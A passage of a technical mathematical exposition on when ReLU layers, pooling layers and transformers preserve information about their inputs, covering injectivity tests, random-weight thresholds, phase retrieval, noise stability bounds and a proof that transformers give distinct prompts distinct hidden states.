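The shape of the allowed set affects what the test proves. Passing it guarantees injectivity if the set is convex or open. Failing it proves a collision within the set if the set is open or strictly convex, because there is then room to move from the failing input to another allowed one. Haider and colleagues show that inputs can pass the test and still collide if the set is neither convex nor open. With the vectors at 120 degrees and no biases, (1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, √3/2) each have two active units, one of them with a sum of exactly zero, and the two weight vectors span. Yet both inputs give (√3/2, 0, 0). The proof that passing guarantees injectivity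 relies on their midpoint, (0, √3/2), which isn't in the set. A collection of photographs is neither open nor convex, so the safe choice is to run the test on a ball or another convex set that contains all of them.

### Why at least 2n outputs are necessary

If an input x isn't orthogonal to any weight vector, then in a layer without biases no unit is active at both x and −x. For the layer to lose no information, the weight vectors of the units active at each of these inputs must span n dimensions. That takes at least n units for each input, so the layer has at least 2n. Haider and colleagues extend the argument to layers with biases by using tx and −tx for a large t. The minimum applies only when the inputs cover the whole space. On the unit disc, the three biased units above were enough.

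Puthawala and colleagues proved that a ReLU layer with exactly 2n units and no biases preserves all information about its input only if its weight vectors are n independent vectors and a negative multiple of each. In such a layer, exactly n units are active on each side of any hyperplane orthogonal to a weight vector φ. When x crosses that hyperplane and the unit with weights φ switches off, another unit must switch on, so its weight vector must be a negative multiple of φ. Any units added to these 2n can have arbitrary weights.

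Nothing in particular about training would produce such pairs. DCGAN, an image generator, has several ReLU layers that each double the width, and Puthawala and colleagues conclude that these layers aren't injective. When they rebuilt the filters in pairs and retrained the generator on photographs of faces, its images scored about as well on standard quality measures, and they could infer its input from an image more accurately.

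### Random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, so it helps to know how wide a random layer must be to be injective. Suppose a layer has n inputs and N units, with independent Gaussian weights and no biases. Any given input activates about half of the units, but injectivity requires at least n active units at every input, including the one that activates the fewest. Puthawala and colleagues proved that, as n grows with the ratio N/n fixed, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 if the ratio is at most 3.3 and to 1 if it is at least 10.5.

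A simple argument gives part of the lower bound. A theorem of Thomas Cover implies that if n is large and there are fewer than 2n random vectors, some input almost certainly switches all of them off. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, apply this to the first 2n units, or slightly fewer. If the ratio is below 3, fewer than n units remain, so fewer than n can be active at that input. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, adds that the remaining units are independent of the chosen input, so only about half of them are active there, which raises the bound to 4.

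Maillard and colleagues also proved that a ratio above about 7.65 is enough, which refuted an earlier geometric estimate of 8.34 for the exact threshold. They predicted a threshold near 6.698 using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. Xie reports that Mihailo Stojnic's *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates* (2024) obtained 6.7004 by a different method, also under unproven assumptions.

Xie proved that a sharp threshold exists and that Maillard and colleagues' formula gives it. The proof replaces the minimum number of active units with an average over all input directions, with more and more weight on those with few active units. The formula for this average uses a hierarchy that describes how strongly the active counts of different directions are correlated. Each hierarchy with finitely many levels gives an upper bound on the threshold, and the computed bounds fall from 7.648 with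 no extra levels to 6.716 with one and 6.698 with sixteen. An exact calculation proves that the threshold is below 7, but the more precise figure of 6.698 comes from ordinary numerical computation.

Transformers commonly use a hidden layer four times as wide as its input. The proved lower bound of 4 only just covers this ratio, but the ratio is well below the numerical threshold of 6.698, so a wide random ReLU layer of this kind almost certainly has collisions. They are unlikely to be found by chance. An input chosen independently of the weights activates about 2n of the 4n units, with a standard deviation of √n. For n = 1,000, having fewer than n active units would be about 32 standard deviations below the mean. Almost any input chosen this way therefore passes the single-input check, and finding the exceptions requires using the weights. Training changes the weights, so the threshold describes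 a layer at initialization, and it doesn't apply to the smoother nonlinearities that many transformers use instead of ReLU.

Puthawala and colleagues found exceptions of this kind in a random layer with a ratio of 2.1, whose inputs were images of handwritten digits. The negative of the average normalized weight vector almost certainly activates fewer than n units. They blended two digits with that vector in varying proportions. Some blends also activated too few units, and their reconstructions from noisy outputs were worse.

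A transformer also has residual connections, which add a block's result to its input, so that the next block receives x + g(x). This sum can be injective even when g is not. If g(t) = max(0, t), g maps all negative numbers to zero, but t + g(t) is t for negative numbers and 2t for positive ones, which is injective. The addition can also create collisions. If g(t) = −t, then g is injective but t + g(t) is always zero. The sum is guaranteed to be injective if g always brings points closer together by at least some fixed factor. If x + g(x) = y + g(y), then g(x) and g(y) are as far apart as x and y, which is impossible under this condition unless x = y. Trained blocks don't necessarily meet this condition. Concatenating x and g(x) instead of adding them would always preserve x.

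### Pooling

Pooling can discard information that a ReLU layer has kept. For example, if the layer's weight matrix is the identity stacked on its negative, each input coordinate t produces two outputs, max(t, 0) and max(−t, 0), which together determine t. One of the two is always zero, so pooling them by sum, Euclidean norm or maximum gives |t|. The pooled layer therefore gives the same output for (1, 1) and (1, −1).

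Bruna and colleagues analyse such layers through phase retrieval, extending work by Jameson Cahill and colleagues on the case p = 2. They study a linear map followed by pooling, with or without a ReLU in between. Without a ReLU, a pool's output depends only on the absolute values of the weighted sums inside it. The pooled outputs can therefore determine x up to sign only if those absolute values do, and even then they may not.

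For p = 2, a pool outputs the length of the vector inside it, and the layer determines x up to sign if and only if the complement property holds for every choice of rotations of the measurement vectors within the pools. To see why, suppose x and y put vectors a and b of equal length into a pool. The directions a + b and a − b are perpendicular, and the components of a and b along each have the same absolute value. Two inputs therefore have the same pooled outputs exactly when some rotation of the measurement vectors within each pool gives them the same absolute values. This condition is harder to check than the complement property for the original vectors alone, because there are infinitely many rotations.

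Max pooling divides the inputs into cones according to which unit in each pool has the largest absolute value. Within one cone, the layer outputs the absolute values of the same selected units, so recovering the input there is ordinary phase retrieval. Inputs from different cones can also produce the same output, and Bruna and colleagues control this through the angles between the images of the cones. Their condition is sufficient, and they extend it to p = 1, but they doubt that it is the best possible.

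With random Gaussian weights and no ReLU, these conditions imply that the pooled outputs determine every x up to sign, with probability 1, if there are at least 2n − 1 pools for p = 2, or at least 4n pools for p = 1 or max pooling. Pool size affects stability but not uniqueness. Bruna and colleagues give no count for random pools with a ReLU, because a random layer can leave too few units active. Puthawala and colleagues note that Bruna and colleagues' criterion for ReLU layers doesn't always agree with injectivity.

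Bruna and colleagues then tried to invert pooled layers numerically, using pools of two units. They adapted alternating projections by scaling the current guess for each pool to match its observed output. Because this method depends heavily on its starting point, they also used training data to choose one. For each pooled output, they found the ten training examples with the most similar pooled outputs and started from the main direction those examples shared. They scored each result by the squared cosine of the angle between the recovered vector and the true one, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale and sign.

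The method exactly recovered MNIST handwritten digits, compressed to 100 dimensions, from 130 pooled measurements. PhaseLift, the semidefinite method of Candès and colleagues, scored 0.48 with the same number of measurements. The other test used 16-by-16-pixel patches from photographs (256 dimensions), with 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing. From 330 measurements, the method averaged 0.97, compared with 0.39 for PhaseLift.

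Both successes used fewer measurements than the 199 for digits and 511 for patches required when p = 2. Those counts guarantee uniqueness for every vector, but digits and photographs occupy only a small part of the space, and the algorithm used training examples to narrow its search. PhaseLift didn't use training examples, so its lower scores don't show that it is worse in general. On random data, where training examples don't help, it did better than alternating projections.

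The three kinds of pooling were about equally hard to invert. With random starting points and random weights, a ReLU before the pooling made recovery easier. With learned starting points, the ReLU sometimes made recovery harder. Bruna and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm having only about half of the entries to work with. Weights fitted to the data were easier to invert than random ones. All of these experiments concern a single layer. Reconstructing images from deep trained networks has since become a separate research area.

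### Why testing each layer isn't enough

If every layer of a network is injective, so is the network. The converse is false, because a later layer only has to separate the vectors that earlier layers produce. In an example from Puthawala and colleagues, an injective ReLU layer is followed by a second ReLU layer whose weight matrix is the identity. The second layer is not injective on all real vectors, since it replaces negative numbers with zero, but the first layer never outputs negative numbers, so the network is still injective. The first layer, however, must be injective, because if it merges two inputs, no later layer can separate them.

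Testing layers separately also overestimates how wide a network has to be. If each layer had to be injective on all real vectors, each would at least double the width, and ten layers would multiply it by at least 1,024. Puthawala and colleagues show that this growth is unnecessary. An injective network maps n-dimensional inputs to an n-dimensional surface, however wide its output is. A random linear map to at least 2n + 1 dimensions almost surely keeps all points of that surface distinct, so a network can widen and narrow repeatedly without losing information.

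In *Deep ReLU networks*, Stojnic (2024) calculated upper bounds on the width required after each layer of a network with random Gaussian weights. For the first four layers, the bounds are 6.70n, 8.27n, 9.49n and 10.12n. Requiring an expansion of 6.7 in every layer would instead give about 2,000n after the fourth. Most of the extra width goes into the first layer, and the fourth needs to be only about 7 percent wider than the third.

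### How hard the exact test is

Checking a single layer on every input means checking each region where the same units stay active. With N units and n inputs, the number of regions can grow as fast as 2ᴺ, or as Nⁿ for a fixed n. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even without biases and with at most two nonzero weights per unit. If a layer has a collision, a list of the units active in a region where one occurs is a short proof of it. No comparably short proof of injectivity is known in general, and no algorithm decides every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

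The proof turns a directed graph into a layer. Each node gets a number, and each arrow becomes a unit that computes the positive part of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. The order of the numbers determines which arrows are active, and the active weight vectors span exactly when the active arrows connect all the nodes. Finding a collision then amounts to disconnecting the graph by removing a set of arrows that contains no cycle, which is NP-hard.

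The difficulty comes mainly from the number of inputs, n, so layers with few inputs are manageable. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for a bad region by declaring units active one at a time. Each step considers at most n + 1 units, and each choice adds an independent weight vector, so the search has at most about (n + 1)ⁿ branches, whatever the number of units. That is 64 branches for n = 3 and about 26 billion for n = 10. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, no comparable algorithm exists for networks with two or more hidden ReLU layers.

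### What can be checked in practice

For a given layer, the following checks go from cheap to expensive.

1. Decide which inputs are allowed. If they are all real vectors and the layer has fewer than 2n units, it loses information.
2. Look for n independent weight vectors that each have a negative multiple among the other weight vectors. If every input activates at least one unit of each pair, as it does when the biases are zero, the layer is injective.
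3. For each input of interest, compute the rank of the weight vectors of the units with positive outputs. If the rank is n, no other input gives the same output. If the active vectors don't span, the vector r from the proof gives a collision, though the second input may not be an allowed one.
4. Search for bad inputs. The negative of the average normalized weight vector is a good place to start, and linear programming can determine whether any input switches off every unit. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove injectivity.
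5. For bounded inputs, estimate how high the biases could be before the test fails, and compare the actual biases with that limit.

Haider and colleagues developed the last check. It assumes that all biases are equal and the weight vectors have full spark. An input has at least n active units if the bias is no higher than the input's nth largest weighted sum. The highest safe bias is therefore the minimum of that nth largest sum over all allowed inputs. For the vectors at 120 degrees, the sums at (0, 1) are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the second largest is −1/2. No other point of the unit disc gives a lower value, which is why −1/2 worked above. In higher dimensions, sampling inputs gives an estimate of the minimum. The estimate can be too high if the sample misses the input that gives the minimum, so a layer that passes by a narrow margin needs closer examination.

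Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image, which allows another shortcut. Puthawala and colleagues show that if all placements of the filters within one small window pass the test, the layer is injective on the whole image. If they fail, the layer may still be injective.

Normalization requires a separate check. Batch normalization uses fixed constants after training, so different inputs always give different outputs as long as its scale factors are nonzero. Layer normalization computes its constants from the input, so different real vectors can give the same output.

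## Measuring how much noise an inversion can tolerate

An observer rarely has the exact activation, because computers round it and its owner may have added noise on purpose. The lower Lipschitz bound, k, limits how far these errors can move the recovered input from the true one.

By the definition of k, any two inputs x and y of a map f satisfy ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ k‖x − y‖. This is equivalent to the inverse stretching distances by at most a factor of 1/k, as *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) points out. Suppose an observer sees z, and say that an input fits if f maps it to within d of z. If x and y both fit, then f(x) and f(y) are at most 2d apart, so x and y are at most 2d/k apart. The true input is among those that fit, so any method that returns a fitting input is off by at most 2d/k.

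The factor 2 arises because the map is nonlinear. In an example from Bandeira and colleagues, the possible outputs form a circle of radius 1 and the true output is (−1, 0). An error slightly larger than 1 can push the observation just past the centre, where the nearest possible output is (1, 0), at distance 2 from the true output. This can't happen with a linear map, because its outputs form a flat subspace, and choosing the nearest output gives an error of at most d/k.

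Multiplying all the weights by ten makes k ten times larger, which helps only if the noise doesn't grow with the signal. The *condition number* doesn't depend on scale. It is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance, divided by the smallest such ratio. If f sends zero to zero, the relative error in the recovered input is at most twice the condition number times the relative noise. With a condition number of 3, noise amounting to 1 percent of the output causes an error of at most 6 percent.

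For a finite set of inputs, such as prompts, the separation margin is easier to use. If the error is less than half the margin, the nearest activation belongs to the true input.

### A unique answer that noise destroys

If e is a small positive number, any two of the measurement vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (e, 1) span the plane. The three vectors therefore have the complement property, and the absolute values of the measurements determine every vector in the plane up to sign. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 apart, even if we flip the sign of one. But (1, 1) gives the absolute values 1, 1 and 1 + e, and (1, −1) gives 1, 1 and 1 − e, so only the third value differs, by 2e.

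For e = 0.01, the third values are 1.01 and 0.99. An observer who sees 1, 1 and 1.00 can't tell which vector produced them, because both fit within 0.01. This pair shows that k is at most 0.02/2 = 0.01. The vectors (1, 0.995) and (1, −1.005) give a slightly tighter bound. Their absolute values, (1, 0.995, 1.005) and (1, 1.005, 0.995), differ by about 0.0141, while the vectors are again 2 apart, so k is at most 0.0071.

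### The strong complement property

No pair does worse than the last one, and a numerical version of the complement property helps to show it. The *lower frame bound* of a group of vectors is the smallest value of the sum of ⟨x, φ⟩² over the group, for x of length 1. It equals the square of the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are those vectors, and it is zero exactly when they don't span the space. Bandeira and colleagues say that a collection has the σ-*strong complement property* if, however one splits it in two, at least one part has a lower frame bound of σ² or more. They proved that, for the largest such σ,

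σ ≤ k ≤ √2 σ.

The proof follows the one for uniqueness, with small inner products in place of zeros. If both parts of a split have lower frame bounds of at most σ², there are unit vectors u and v such that the measurements of u in the first part and of v in the second are small. The absolute values of the measurements of u + v and u − v then differ by at most √8 σ in total, while the two vectors are 2 apart, so k ≤ √2 σ. For the other inequality, take a pair x and y with ratio k, and put the measurements on which they have opposite signs into one part. The squared measurements of x + y in that part and of x − y in the other add up to the squared distance between the two outputs, so neither part can have a lower frame bound above k².

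*Stability in Phase Retrieval* (Xia, Xu and Xu, 2024) quotes an exact formula by Balan and Wang, in which k² is the minimum, over all splits of the vectors into two groups, of the sum of the groups' lower frame bounds. In the example, the worst split separates (1, 0), whose lower frame bound is 0, from (0, 1) and (0.01, 1), whose joint lower frame bound is about 0.00005. So k is about √0.00005, or 0.0071, and the condition number is about 200. Changing the third vector to (1, 1) raises k to 0.618 and reduces the condition number to 2.8.

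Both the bounds and the formula require checking every split, so they are practical only for small collections. For larger ones, the structure of the measurements can reveal a problem. Bandeira and colleagues show that inversion tends to be sensitive to noise when each vector overlaps appreciably only with its neighbours. A signal made of two distant components, u + v, gives nearly the same absolute values as u − v, because hardly any measurement responds to both. In their example, with four measurements per dimension, σ² is at most 16/n in n dimensions.

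The minimum number of measurements is also a poor choice in high dimensions. *The Cahill-Casazza-Daubechies Problem on Hölder Stable Phase Retrieval* (Freeman and Taylor, 2025) cites a proof by Balan and Wang that all sets of 2n − 1 vectors that allow phase retrieval become severely unstable as n grows. Random vectors avoid this if their number is a large enough multiple of n. All known explicit constructions with a number of vectors proportional to n still become arbitrarily unstable as n grows.

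### ReLU layers

For a ReLU layer, the relevant groups are the sets of active units. Let A be the smallest lower frame bound of the active weight vectors at any input. The active-set test asks only whether A is positive. Freeman and Haider proved that every injective ReLU layer satisfies

½√A ≤ k ≤ √A.

The upper bound holds because some open region of inputs has the worst active set. The layer is a linear map plus a constant throughout that region, and it multiplies distances in one direction by exactly √A.

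The proof of the lower bound, like the proof of injectivity, considers the units active at the midpoint of two inputs x and y. If such a unit is active at both inputs, its outputs differ by |⟨x − y, φ⟩|. If it is active at only one, say x, its output at y is zero, so the outputs differ by the output at x. At the midpoint, the unit's weighted sum is at least the bias, so the sum at x exceeds the bias by at least as much as the sum at y falls short of it. The output at x is therefore at least half of |⟨x − y, φ⟩|. Squaring the output differences and adding them over all units active at the midpoint gives at least ¼A‖x − y‖², and the square root of that is the bound.

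This bound replaced one of √(A/2N) by Puthawala and colleagues, where N is the number of units. They followed the line from x to y through as many as N regions, which weakened their bound. For A = 1 and N = 1,000, their bound guarantees k ≥ 0.022, while the new one guarantees k ≥ 0.5.

k can be smaller than √A, although researchers once conjectured that the two are always equal. Pairing each weight vector with its negative gives a counterexample. One such pair turns 1 and −1, which are 2 apart, into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart, so k is 0.707 although A is 1. Freeman and Haider leave open whether the constant ½ can be raised. This example shows that it can't exceed 0.707, and they cite numerical evidence that it can't be raised at all.

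An injective leaky ReLU layer can be as fragile as the example with e = 0.01, because a single unit that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 has k = 0.01. Puthawala and colleagues note that if the weights also pass the ReLU test, k has a positive lower bound that doesn't depend on this multiplier.

### Why no design has a condition number of 1

Many linear maps, such as rotations, preserve all distances and so have a condition number of 1. Neither absolute values nor a ReLU layer can achieve a condition number of 1, no matter how many measurements one uses or how well one chooses them.

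| Map | Lowest possible condition number, real vectors | Complex vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | √(π/(π − 2)) ≈ 1.659 | √(4/(4 − π)) ≈ 2.159 |
| Squared absolute values | √3 ≈ 1.732 | 2 |
| ReLU layer | √2 ≈ 1.414 | not applicable |

Xia and colleagues proved the first row by averaging. Restricting a map to a plane cannot raise its condition number, so it is enough to prove the bound on a plane. Let x and y be perpendicular vectors of length 1, so they are √2 apart whatever their signs. For a measurement vector a, the squared difference between |⟨a, x⟩| and |⟨a, y⟩| is ‖a‖² − 2|⟨a, x⟩⟨a, y⟩|. The subtracted term is the loss from taking absolute values, and it averages 2/π times ‖a‖² over all rotations of the pair. For at least one pair, the total squared difference over all measurements is no larger than average, so k² is at most ½(1 − 2/π) times the sum of all the ‖a‖². The square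 of the largest stretch is at least half that sum, so its ratio to k² is at least π/(π − 2).

The bound is tight, because Gaussian measurements come arbitrarily close to it when their number is a large enough multiple of n. Bandeira and colleagues' earlier estimate of σ guaranteed only a condition number of about 7.7 in the same limit. In the plane, the best three vectors are at 120 degrees to each other, with a condition number of √3. For any odd number of measurements in the plane, equally spaced directions are best. Xia and colleagues conjecture the same for even numbers, but their own formula contradicts this, since four equally spaced directions give 1.85, while adding a zero vector to the best three gives only 1.73.

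Peng and colleagues proved the second row, for the ordinary Euclidean distance between outputs. They studied squared values because in many devices the noise enters after squaring. Squared values need a different distance between inputs, because with the ordinary one the ratio of output distance to input distance has no upper limit. For example, 1,000 and 1,001 are 1 apart, but their squares differ by 2,001. For real vectors, they use ‖x − y‖ times ‖x + y‖, which for single numbers is exactly the difference of the squares. Because the input distances differ, comparing 1.732 with 1.659 doesn't tell us which kind of measurement is more stable.

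*The Optimal Condition Number for ReLU Function* (Xia and Zhou, 2025) bounds k for ReLU layers by comparing the outputs at x and −x. Without biases, no unit has a positive output at both inputs, so the squared distance between the outputs is the sum of their squared lengths. If U is the layer's largest stretch, that sum is at most 2U²‖x‖². The squared distance between the inputs is 4‖x‖², so k² is at most U²/2. As with injectivity on the whole space, adding biases can't raise this limit.

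The identity stacked on its negative reaches √2 exactly, and Xia and Zhou proved that sufficiently wide Gaussian layers come close to √2. They conclude that random initial weights may be the best choice for preserving distances. But a large random layer with fewer units per input than the injectivity threshold of about 6.7 almost certainly has k = 0.

### Infinite dimensions and fine detail

In finitely many dimensions, absolute values that determine every vector up to sign or phase always have a positive k, but in infinitely many dimensions k is always zero. Grohs and colleagues prove both facts. To see why the second holds, take any signal f. Its measurements have finite total energy, so a finite group of them captures nearly all of it. Because the space is infinite-dimensional, some signal h of the same size as f is orthogonal to every vector in that group. Each measurement is then zero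 or nearly zero for at least one of f and h, so f + h and f − h have almost the same absolute values, although they are far apart.

A digital image or recording samples a continuous signal as finitely many numbers, and its dimension grows with the resolution. Grohs and colleagues describe spaces of band-limited signals (signals with no frequencies above a fixed limit) on which k shrinks exponentially with the dimension. For one version of the short-time Fourier transform, which analyses a sound in short overlapping windows, k can shrink exponentially in the square of the dimension.

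Prior knowledge about the signal can limit the error that noise causes. Cahill, Casazza and Daubechies studied signals whose fine detail fades quickly. They took a sequence of ever larger subspaces V₁, V₂, … and let G(m) be a bound on 1/k for signals in Vₘ. They required the size of the part of the signal outside each Vₘ, relative to the whole signal, to be at most a constant times G(m + 1)^(−γ), for some γ > 1. Detail must therefore be smaller where the next level is harder to recover. For signals of bounded size in this class, they proved in 2016 that the error is at most a constant times the (γ − 1)/γ power of the difference in absolute values, a property called *Hölder stability*. For γ = 2 the power is ½, so reducing the noise 100-fold reduces the error bound only 10-fold.

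They asked whether the power could be 1, which would make the error proportional to the noise. In December 2025, Freeman and Taylor showed that the answer depends on how the measurements relate to the subspaces. Their counterexample compares the signals e₁ + c·eₘ and e₁ − c·eₘ, where e₁ is a coarse component, eₘ a fine one and c a small number. Only measurements that respond to both components reveal the relative sign, and those measurements have a weight of at most 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 20, the absolute values of the two signals' measurements differ by about a millionth of the distance between the signals. This fraction tends to zero as m grows, so no positive k works for every m. For γ = 2, the example rules out any power above ⅔.

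In their positive example, every measurement of a fine component also includes some of the coarse one. The vectors are e₁ and αₙe₁ + eₙ, and the allowed signals have an nth coefficient smaller than αₙ times the first. The fine part therefore never changes the sign of a measurement, so taking absolute values does not lose the fine part's own sign. The error is at most 1.07 times the difference in absolute values. Holography similarly adds a known reference wave to the unknown one.

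These results suggest that when a high-resolution signal is known only through absolute values, its coarse content is more reliable than its fine detail. Noise much smaller than a detail can reverse the detail's sign, causing an error twice the detail's size. Reconstructing at a higher resolution doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires a larger subspace with a smaller k. Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. Freeman and Taylor note that when two passages of audio are separated by silence, changing the sign of one doesn't change how the audio sounds.

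### Noise through many layers

Lower Lipschitz bounds multiply when layers are stacked. If the first layer keeps at least a fraction k₁ of every distance and the second at least k₂, together they keep at least k₁k₂. Ten layers with k = 0.5 are guaranteed to keep only 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of every distance, so in the worst case an error in the last activation becomes 1,024 times larger in the recovered input. With this combined k and d = 0.001, the bound 2d/k is about 2.05, which guarantees nothing if all inputs have length at most 1, because no two of them are more than 2 apart.

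Small differences between single-layer bounds therefore matter a lot. For ten layers with 1,000 units each and A = 1, Puthawala and colleagues' bound allows an amplification of about 3 × 10¹⁶, compared with 1,024 for Freeman and Haider's.

Some of this amplification may only reflect scale, since a layer that halves every distance also has k = 0.5. Condition numbers remove that effect, and they also multiply across layers. For ten ReLU layers that each have the minimum condition number of √2, the product is 32.

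The product of the layers' k values is a guaranteed lower bound on k for the whole network, but it can be far below the true value. Suppose a ReLU layer turns t into max(0, t) and max(0, −t), and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first. The ReLU layer has k = 0.707. The subtraction has k = 0 on all real pairs, since (1, 0) and (2, 1) both give 1. The product is therefore zero, but the two layers together return t exactly and have k = 1, because the ReLU layer never outputs two different pairs with the same difference. Even when every layer has a positive k, the product can be too low, because the direction that one layer shrinks most may be one that the next layer preserves.

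### Estimating stability at a particular input

The bound k describes the worst pair of inputs, and most inputs may be far from any such pair. For example, a large random layer with four ReLU units per input dimension and no biases almost certainly has k = 0. At a typical input, though, about half of the units are active. By standard results on random matrices, the smallest singular value of the active units' weight matrix is about (√2 − 1)/(√2 + 1), or 17 percent, of the largest, so the layer's condition number near such an input is only about 6.

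One can compute this local stability from the *Jacobian*, the matrix J of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In a ReLU network, J is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, changing the input by h changes the output by exactly Jh. The smallest singular value of J is therefore the local version of k, and the corresponding singular vector is the input change that is hardest to detect. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) uses this approach to study how stability depends on which units are active.

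In a layer with weight vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), all three units are active at the input (2, 1), and the smallest singular value of J is 1. At (2, −1) the third unit is off, and the value falls to 0.07 because only the second unit still responds to x₂, and only weakly. An error in the activations can then grow about 14-fold during inversion. Switching off a unit reduces noise tolerance most when its weights point in a direction that the other active units barely cover.

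For a large network, J may be too big to store, but iterative methods can estimate its smallest singular value from products of J and its transpose with vectors. Standard software can compute these products. If the allowed inputs vary only in some directions, as photographs do, one should restrict h to those directions. The Jacobian is less useful for text, because two different prompts can't be arbitrarily close together.

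Random noise also causes less error than the worst case, because little of it falls in the weakest direction. Suppose J has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, with one singular value of 0.01 and 99 equal to 1. An output error entirely in the weak direction grows 100-fold under inversion, while an error of the same total size spread randomly over all the outputs typically grows only about 10-fold. Cramér–Rao bounds, which limit how accurate an unbiased estimate can be, extend this calculation to nonlinear maps.

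Even where the local value is good, a distant input can have nearly the same activation. For example, |t| has a derivative of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, yet it maps 1 and −1 to the same value. Suppose we measure the absolute values of a vector's inner products with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 1). At (1, 1), the smallest singular value of J is exactly 1, so small errors don't grow. While the error stays below about 0.007, no vector near (1, −1) fits the observation within the same error. Above that level, some observations fit vectors near both points, and the recovered vector can jump by 2. One can search for such distant inputs by minimizing the ratio of output distance to input distance from many starting pairs, but any pair found gives only an upper bound on k.

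## Checking whether a language model gives every prompt its own hidden state

Because a language model's possible prompts form a finite set, uniqueness is much easier to achieve than it is for real vectors, which can be arbitrarily close to each other. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives every prompt a different hidden state, and that training doesn't change this. Their theorem assumes the following:

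- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Attention looks only to the left, each block has at least one attention head, and hidden states consist of at least four numbers. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector.
- Every component is an analytic function of the weights, which excludes functions with corners, such as ReLU.
- The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or uniform one, so no exact value has a positive probability.
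- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The training examples in each step can be any at all.

Then, with probability one, no two prompts have the same final-layer hidden state at their last positions. The proof also works for any earlier layer, because the first few blocks of a transformer form a smaller transformer. An earlier theorem by Denis Sutter and colleagues covered only the hidden states at all positions taken together, and only before training.

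### The proof

For two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last hidden states in a model with weights θ. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0.

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, as well as quotients whose denominator is never zero. Attention uses ratios of sums of exponentials, and layer normalization divides by the square root of a variance plus a small positive constant, which is never zero, so h is analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. In the second case, random weights drawn from a distribution with a density avoid that set with probability one.

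A toy model with a single weight θ shows why corners in the activation function ρ matter. The model maps the prompts 1 and 2 to the hidden states ρ(θ) and ρ(2θ). If ρ is ReLU, which has a corner at zero, the prompts have the same hidden state for every θ ≤ 0, because both outputs are zero. If ρ is SiLU, the smooth function t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) that many language models use, they have the same hidden state only at θ = 0 and θ ≈ −0.88.

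One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere, even if no real model has similar weights. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set all the weights in the blocks to zero. Each block then passes its input on unchanged, so the last hidden state is the last token's vector plus its position's vector, and one can choose these vectors so that the sum differs between the prompts. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, they must differ at an earlier position. One attention head can then make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ, and copy a number that depends on the token there. This construction uses three perpendicular directions, each with entries that sum to zero, which is why hidden states need at least four numbers.

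Each pair of prompts therefore excludes only a measure-zero set of weights. Since there are finitely many pairs, together they also exclude only a measure-zero set. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends this argument to output distributions by applying it to the difference between two distributions.

Training could still cause collisions if a gradient step moved a whole region of weights into the measure-zero set where collisions occur. Some steps do collapse regions. For example, with the loss θ²/2, a step of size 1 takes every θ to θ − θ = 0. A step can collapse a region only where the determinant of its Jacobian is zero. This determinant is also analytic, so it is nonzero outside a set of measure zero if it is nonzero at a single point. When all weights are zero, it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ, where η is the step size, d is the width of the hidden state, and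 w is the difference between the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. Both η and ‖w‖ are below 1, so the determinant is positive at that point. The step is therefore locally invertible outside a set of measure zero and can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The weights still have a density after the step, so the same argument applies to the next one.

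### Models that the theorem leaves out

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known language models and found that all were analytic. Słowikowski and Majewski note that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, meets the theorem's conditions. Its architecture does meet them, but no real model has been trained by gradient descent in exact arithmetic.

Newer models often encode positions differently than the theorem assumes. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families use rotary encodings, which change the attention weights between positions but add nothing to the token vectors. Without a special token to mark the start, such a model gives the prompts "a", "a a" and "a a a" the same hidden state, whatever its parameters are. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and here those vectors are all equal, so the average is the same for any attention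 weights. Every position therefore has the same hidden state after the first layer, and by the same reasoning after every later layer. A start token removes this collision, because its share of the average can change with the number of copies of "a".

Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows for such cases. For each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for every setting of the weights, or the collision-free settings form an open, dense set whose complement has measure zero. "Open" means that a small enough change to collision-free weights can't create a collision. To know which case applies, one still has to find a setting that separates the prompts.

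Collisions also occur when two tokens have the same embedding vector, because swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. Random starting weights make identical vectors practically impossible, but a developer can introduce them by adding several tokens to a trained model and giving them all the same vector. The collisions then remain unless further training separates the vectors.

Von Strauss extends the theorem to training with idealized, smooth versions of other optimizers, such as Adam. The extension doesn't cover low-precision updates or hard clipping of weights or gradients. Clipping every weight to the range from −1 to 1, for instance, gives a weight a positive probability of being exactly 1, but the proof assumes that every exact value has probability zero.

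### Why uniqueness comes without a margin

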